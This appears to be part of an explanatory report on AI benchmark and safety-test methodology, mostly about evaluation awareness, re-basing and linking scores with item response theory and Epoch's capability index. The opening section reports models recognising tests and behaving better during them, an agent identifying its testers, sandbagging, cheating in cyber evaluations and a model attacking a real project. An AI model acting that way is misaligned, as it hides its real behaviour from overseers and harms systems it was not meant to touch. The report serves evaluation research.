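Most of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. If a model can tell when it is being tested, a near-perfect safety score may show only that it behaves well during tests. Suppose that, in a certain kind of situation, a model acts harmfully 5% of the time, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the evaluator will see harmful behaviour in only 0.5% of them and may conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is.

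Models represent some difference between tests and ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear probe on the activations could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it covers, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best-performing layer. This is well above chance but far from perfect. A probe might also pick up differences in format or topic that don't affect what the model does.

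*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses experiments on 37 open models to study separately how models detect a test, whether detection changes their behaviour, and whether apparent awareness is only a reaction to the format. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of evaluation awareness was measured.

Before relying on a test, evaluators can also measure how easily models recognise it as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) provides an open tool for this, along with transcripts from current safety tests and ordinary use. The tool works with any test written for Inspect, AISI's open testing software. An organiser moving to a new domain could use it to check whether the new test is harder to recognise than the old one. Keeping the items secret does not ensure this, because a model can recognise a typical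 test scenario it has never seen.

Agents can also learn about a test by inspecting the computer they are running on. AISI placed an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide who was running the test, but the agent still identified AISI by name and worked out who one of the operators was.

In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI cyber test. When AISI later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, or they may have recognised the replay as a test. Models can also distort capability tests by deliberately doing badly, which would make a saturated test look unsaturated. Cheating makes a test look more saturated than it is, and AISI has found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

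### Unfamiliar tests and real conditions

A test that is new to every model can still differ from the situations that matter. Zero Energy had no cloud services, which most organisations rely on, and no security staff to detect and respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards and one of the standard Windows protections. These conditions made the attack easier than it might be elsewhere. However, the network also had no real users to make mistakes and none of the outdated systems that many organisations still run, which may have made the attack harder.

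The UK's National Cyber Security Centre concluded from the result that it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, Help Net Security reports. But it said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The test had no defenders, so although it can support the centre's conclusion, it can't show how often such attacks would succeed.

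Guardrail tests differ from real use mainly in how common harmful requests are. Harmful requests made up 93% of Young's new prompts, but most chatbot users ask harmless questions. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and Qwen3Guard performed as it did in Young's study, with its weaker result on new prompts, then out of a million requests it would stop about 330 of the 1,000 harmful ones and mishandle about 88,000 harmless ones. An operator would probably find the mishandled harmless requests more urgent, but Young's new test set included only ten harmless prompts, too few to measure that error rate reliably.

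### The case for publishing safety tests

Keeping a safety test private makes it harder to train on, but also harder for outsiders to check. In its comparison of cyber benchmarks, Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in the public benchmark CyberGym had descriptions too vague to solve reliably, so it lowered the score ceiling to 95%. For an internal benchmark from the security company XBOW, it had to read the scores off a chart and could not confirm how the test worked. Readers could likewise misread Young's study without its published breakdown of harmful and harmless prompts, because the headline drops in accuracy combine two different effects.

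Private tests can also contain errors, and outsiders depend on the organisation that runs them to find and disclose these, as AISI did with the setup error in Zero Energy. Published tests let other researchers repeat a result, try different settings and run the same test on other models. A developer without a large safety team can use them before releasing a model. AISI published dozens of its evaluations in 2024 to support safety research, and has since released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the isolated environments meant to contain them.

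The argument for publishing test material is weaker when the material is dangerous. A detailed exercise in attacking networks can help someone train a model to attack them, and a list of prompts that get past a guardrail helps people who want to do the same. Organisers can instead publish the scoring rules, the mix of items and a sample of harmless items, and let independent reviewers inspect the rest in confidence.

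They could also release tests once the leading models have saturated them, since the tests then provide little information about those models for secrecy to protect. Releasing a cyber range would still be risky. The Last Ones, for example, no longer challenges the strongest models, but it would still be useful for training weaker open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove.

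## Comparing scores before and after re-basing

Re-basing is meant to lower a benchmark's scores, so when it succeeds, scores from before and after can't be compared directly. For example, a chart that joined the old and new versions of Artificial Analysis's index would show a sudden fall in January 2026, even though no model had got worse.

School examinations have a milder version of the problem. The SAT, an American university admissions test, gets a new version at every national sitting, and *Module 10 Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* (2025) explains that test writers can rarely make two versions equally difficult. Testing organisations therefore convert scores from one version to the scale of another. Specialists call this equating only if both versions measure the same thing equally reliably and nobody has a reason to prefer one of them. They call looser conversions linking. A re-based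 benchmark deliberately breaks these conditions, so its organisers can at best link the old and new scores.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Most methods for linking AI benchmarks come from item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In the logistic version, the probability that a system gets an item right is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

- θ is the system's ability.
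- b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a system has a 50% chance of getting it right.
- a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that point.

With a = 1, a system answers an item correctly 73% of the time if its ability is one unit above the item's difficulty, and 95% of the time if its ability is three units above.

The formula also shows why saturated items reveal little about ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) selects items whose difficulty is close to a model's ability, because these carry the most information about it. For the logistic curve, the information in one answer is a²P(1 − P). This is about 25 times as large at P = 0.5 as at P = 0.99, so a test of items that a system gets right 99% of the time must be about 25 times as long to measure ability as precisely as a test of items it gets right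 half the time.

### Linking two tests through anchor systems

Rearranging the formula gives the log-odds of success:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b)

As an approximation, one can treat a whole test as a single item and its score as P. If the old and new tests have the same a, a system's log-odds fall by a(b_new − b_old) between them. Ability has dropped out, so every fixed system should lose the same amount, whether it is weak or strong. Organisers can measure that amount by running a few anchor systems on both tests:

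| Anchor | Old score | New score | Old log-odds | New log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.80 | 2.94 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.60 | 1.73 | 0.41 | 1.33 |

The mean difference is 1.41. With 1,000 items in each test, the differences have standard errors between 0.11 and 0.17, so chance could explain why they are not identical. If a new system scores 0.75 on the new test, its log-odds are 1.10. Adding 1.41 gives 2.51, or an estimated score of about 0.925 on the old test.

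A frozen anchor's score changes only when the test changes. If organisers withdraw the shared training set but keep the test, the anchors score the same as before, and any fall in the entrants' scores reflects the systems they built under the new rule. Running a 2021 LivDet detector unchanged on the 2025 test, for example, would help separate the effect of the new training rule from that of the new test data.

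Anchor models that trained on the old items distort the link between old and new scores. GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.03 in log-odds from GSM8k to its hidden counterpart GSM1k, while Math-Shepherd's fell by 0.44. People found the two tests about equally hard, so an organiser who used Math-Shepherd as the only anchor would wrongly conclude that GSM1k was harder.

### When one constant does not fit

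Suppose that anchors A and B swap scores on the new test, so that A scores 0.70 and B 0.80. The differences become 2.10 for A, 0.81 for B and 1.33 for C. Their mean is still 1.41, but it is now far from the differences for A and B. The new system's 0.75 would correspond to 0.96 on the old test using A's difference, but to 0.87 using B's.

With 1,000 items per test, the differences for A and B are about six standard errors apart, so the new test must at least partly measure a different ability, one in which B is better than A. With only 100 items per test, the gap would be about two standard errors, and the organisers could not be sure of this.

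Allowing the two tests to differ in discrimination doesn't help when two anchors change order between tests, because a rising line cannot reverse the order of two systems. It can even hide the change. The mean-sigma method chooses a slope and a shift that give the anchors the same average and spread on both tests. Swapping two anchors' scores on one test leaves the average and spread unchanged, so the method returns the same conversion. Organisers therefore have to check the anchors one by one.

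In the PAN contests on detecting machine-written text, four detectors have scores on both the 2025 and 2026 tests. In log-odds, two of them fell by 1.1 and 1.7, and the other two rose by 0.7 each. The conversion to log-odds is rough because the scores are composites, but no single constant comes close to linking the two years' scores. The detectors' AUCs barely changed, so linking those instead might have worked.

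Anchors that are too alike can agree on a link between old and new scores simply because they are alike. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, point out that when two tests cannot be equated, the right conversion may differ between groups of test-takers. Organisers could check for this by calculating the link separately for different groups, such as company and university detectors. Most new domains in the image-classifier experiments preserved the broad ranking, so a single link may often be enough for systems of one kind.

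Even a good link is reliable only within the range of the anchors. In the original example, a straight line through the raw scores also fits all three anchors and also converts 0.75 to 0.925. But for a system that scores 0.30 on the new test, the straight line gives an old score of 0.70, the constant shift 0.64 and the mean-sigma method 0.54. For a system that scores 0.95, the straight line gives an impossible 1.025.

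Scores near 0 or 1 also make the comparison less reliable, because small changes in them are large in log-odds, and a saturated benchmark has many scores near 1. If an anchor's old score were 0.99 instead of 0.98, its log-odds difference between the tests would grow by 0.7, half the shift in the example. The best recent systems are therefore poor anchors on the old test. A new test can also be too hard to link. The leading models' first scores on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 0.1% to 0.5%, a spread of 1.6 in log-odds, but a few lucky moves could account for much of that.

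### Epoch AI's common scale

The same idea extends to many benchmarks at once, since every model that has taken several of them acts as an anchor. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 language models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the possible combinations. Some came from the research group Epoch AI's own tests and others from outside sources, where test conditions varied. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Their formula is the logistic one with a benchmark in place of an item:

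score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C is capability, D is difficulty and α is the slope, which is steeper when a benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. The team used a program to find the values that brought predicted scores closest to the real ones. Adding the same number to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so the team fixed the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, at 0. They also fixed its slope at 1 to set the size of the units.

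The fitted model accounts for about 86% of the variation in scores. On its scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. When the team repeatedly dropped random benchmarks, the median estimate of this rate was 0.54, so the trend does not depend on a few benchmarks.

The fit was worse where developers had specialised. Claude models scored higher than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. This is the swapped-anchor problem on a larger scale. Ho and colleagues also warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, which few models do well on yet. Each benchmark counts separately, so including both an old benchmark and a close successor would give that type of task twice the weight.

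Epoch AI maintains a version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks as of June 2026, according to its *Overview*. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the switch was meant to provide better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. These two models only fix the units, and all the models with scores on several benchmarks still link those benchmarks together. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustment for guessing and similar effects.

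Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. They give Astra a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

Two benchmarks with the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, show what such a gap means in ordinary scores. The last two rows apply Epoch AI's formula to the two leading models:

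| | WeirdML (machine-learning tasks) | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at ECI 169 | 87% | 99.3% |
| Expected score at ECI 174 | 91% | 99.8% |

ARC-AGI separated models near its own difficulty much better than WeirdML did, but it saturated sooner. WeirdML should still show a four-point gap between the leading models. An organiser who wants a benchmark to last may therefore prefer tasks that vary widely in difficulty, even though the test will separate similar models less clearly.

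Saturation still affects the index, because the Bayesian model cannot handle a score of exactly 100%, and Epoch AI enters it as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. In log-odds, 99.9% is 6.9 and 99% is 4.6, so the cut-off can matter a good deal for a model with several perfect scores. Epoch AI also refits all the data together when new results arrive, which can change past values, so a chart should take all its values from the same fit.

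*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* describes Anthropic's own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks. The online summary *Epoch AI* explains that too little data connects these benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### Linking item by item

Ho and colleagues used whole-benchmark scores because many benchmarks do not publish results for each item. When item results are available, linking can require less testing. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used answers from more than 3,000 models on five benchmarks. They split the items into batches, estimated each batch's difficulties separately, and linked the batches with the mean-sigma method, using all the models as anchors. Their program then gives each new model the items that should be most useful for estimating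 its ability. On HellaSwag, 41 of 5,600 items were enough to estimate ability to within 0.16 on average, on a scale that runs from about −3 to 3.

The method in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) comes closest to re-basing while keeping old and new scores comparable. It uses a panel of models to estimate the difficulty of a fixed set of items. When a new model is too strong or too weak for those items, the method generates others near the limit of the model's ability and places them on the existing scale.

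Few contests have enough entrants for item-level methods. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) points out that school tests have many test-takers and few items, while language-model benchmarks can have tens of thousands of items and only tens of models. With so few models, estimates based only on right and wrong answers become unstable. The paper also uses which wrong option each model prefers, and gets useful estimates from only five models. This method works only for multiple-choice tests, so it would not help a fingerprint contest with three entrants.

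Researchers also disagree about whether a single ability is enough to explain models' scores. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one may be enough for language models, because they all begin by learning to predict internet text. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) cautions that items can measure several abilities even when the average correlation between them is high. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index with human* replaces the single scale with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models.

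*The Invariance of Latent and Observed Linking Functions* (Dorans et al., 2014) explains that two total scores must measure the same dimension to be linked, but that dimension can combine several abilities. A benchmark that mixes algebra and geometry can therefore be linked to a harder one with the same mixture. Moving the test to a new domain is risky because it may change the mixture.

### Whether the distances mean anything

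*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* accepts that the ECI orders models reasonably well but denies that its distances measure how much better one model is than another. Those distances depend on the choice of a logistic curve, and other curves may fit equally well. In Ho and colleagues' own check, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 versus 0.864). The essay also argues that benchmark makers choose tasks to separate current models, so a trend in the index may partly reflect changes in the benchmarks. The fit can separate those changes from improvement in the models only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

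This objection is strongest against claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues found that the pace of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. The objection is weaker against converting a score from a new test to an old one. In the worked example, the choice of curve made no practical difference to the conversion within the anchors' range.

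### What organisers should keep fixed

The simplest safeguard is for organisers to run the same frozen baseline systems on every edition. They need to preserve each system's weights, software, prompts and decision threshold, which is easier with open-weight models than with commercial ones that a developer can change or withdraw. The baselines should include several kinds of system, with scores that span the range entrants are likely to reach. SAFE's organisers used existing detectors to set the difficulty of their speech test, and could run the same detectors on later editions.

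If the new test keeps some old items, every entrant can serve as an anchor because it answers items from both editions. The old items must stay hidden, or entrants may train on them and make the new items look harder by comparison. They should also include the more difficult old items, because items that every system gets right cannot help link the scores. With 200 old items, a score of 0.85 has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so a small batch is better for linking whole editions than for tracking one system.

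Organisers should also publish every system's score in each domain. Suppose a detector scores 0.95 on a familiar scanner and 0.60 on a new one. If the new scanner's share of the test falls from half to a fifth, the same detector's overall score rises from 0.775 to 0.88. With separate scores, readers can correct for the change in proportions, and organisers can link old and new scores in the familiar domain even if the anchors imply different conversions for the new one. In that case, organisers should start a new series for the new domain and publish the anchors' scores beside it, without converting them to the old scale.
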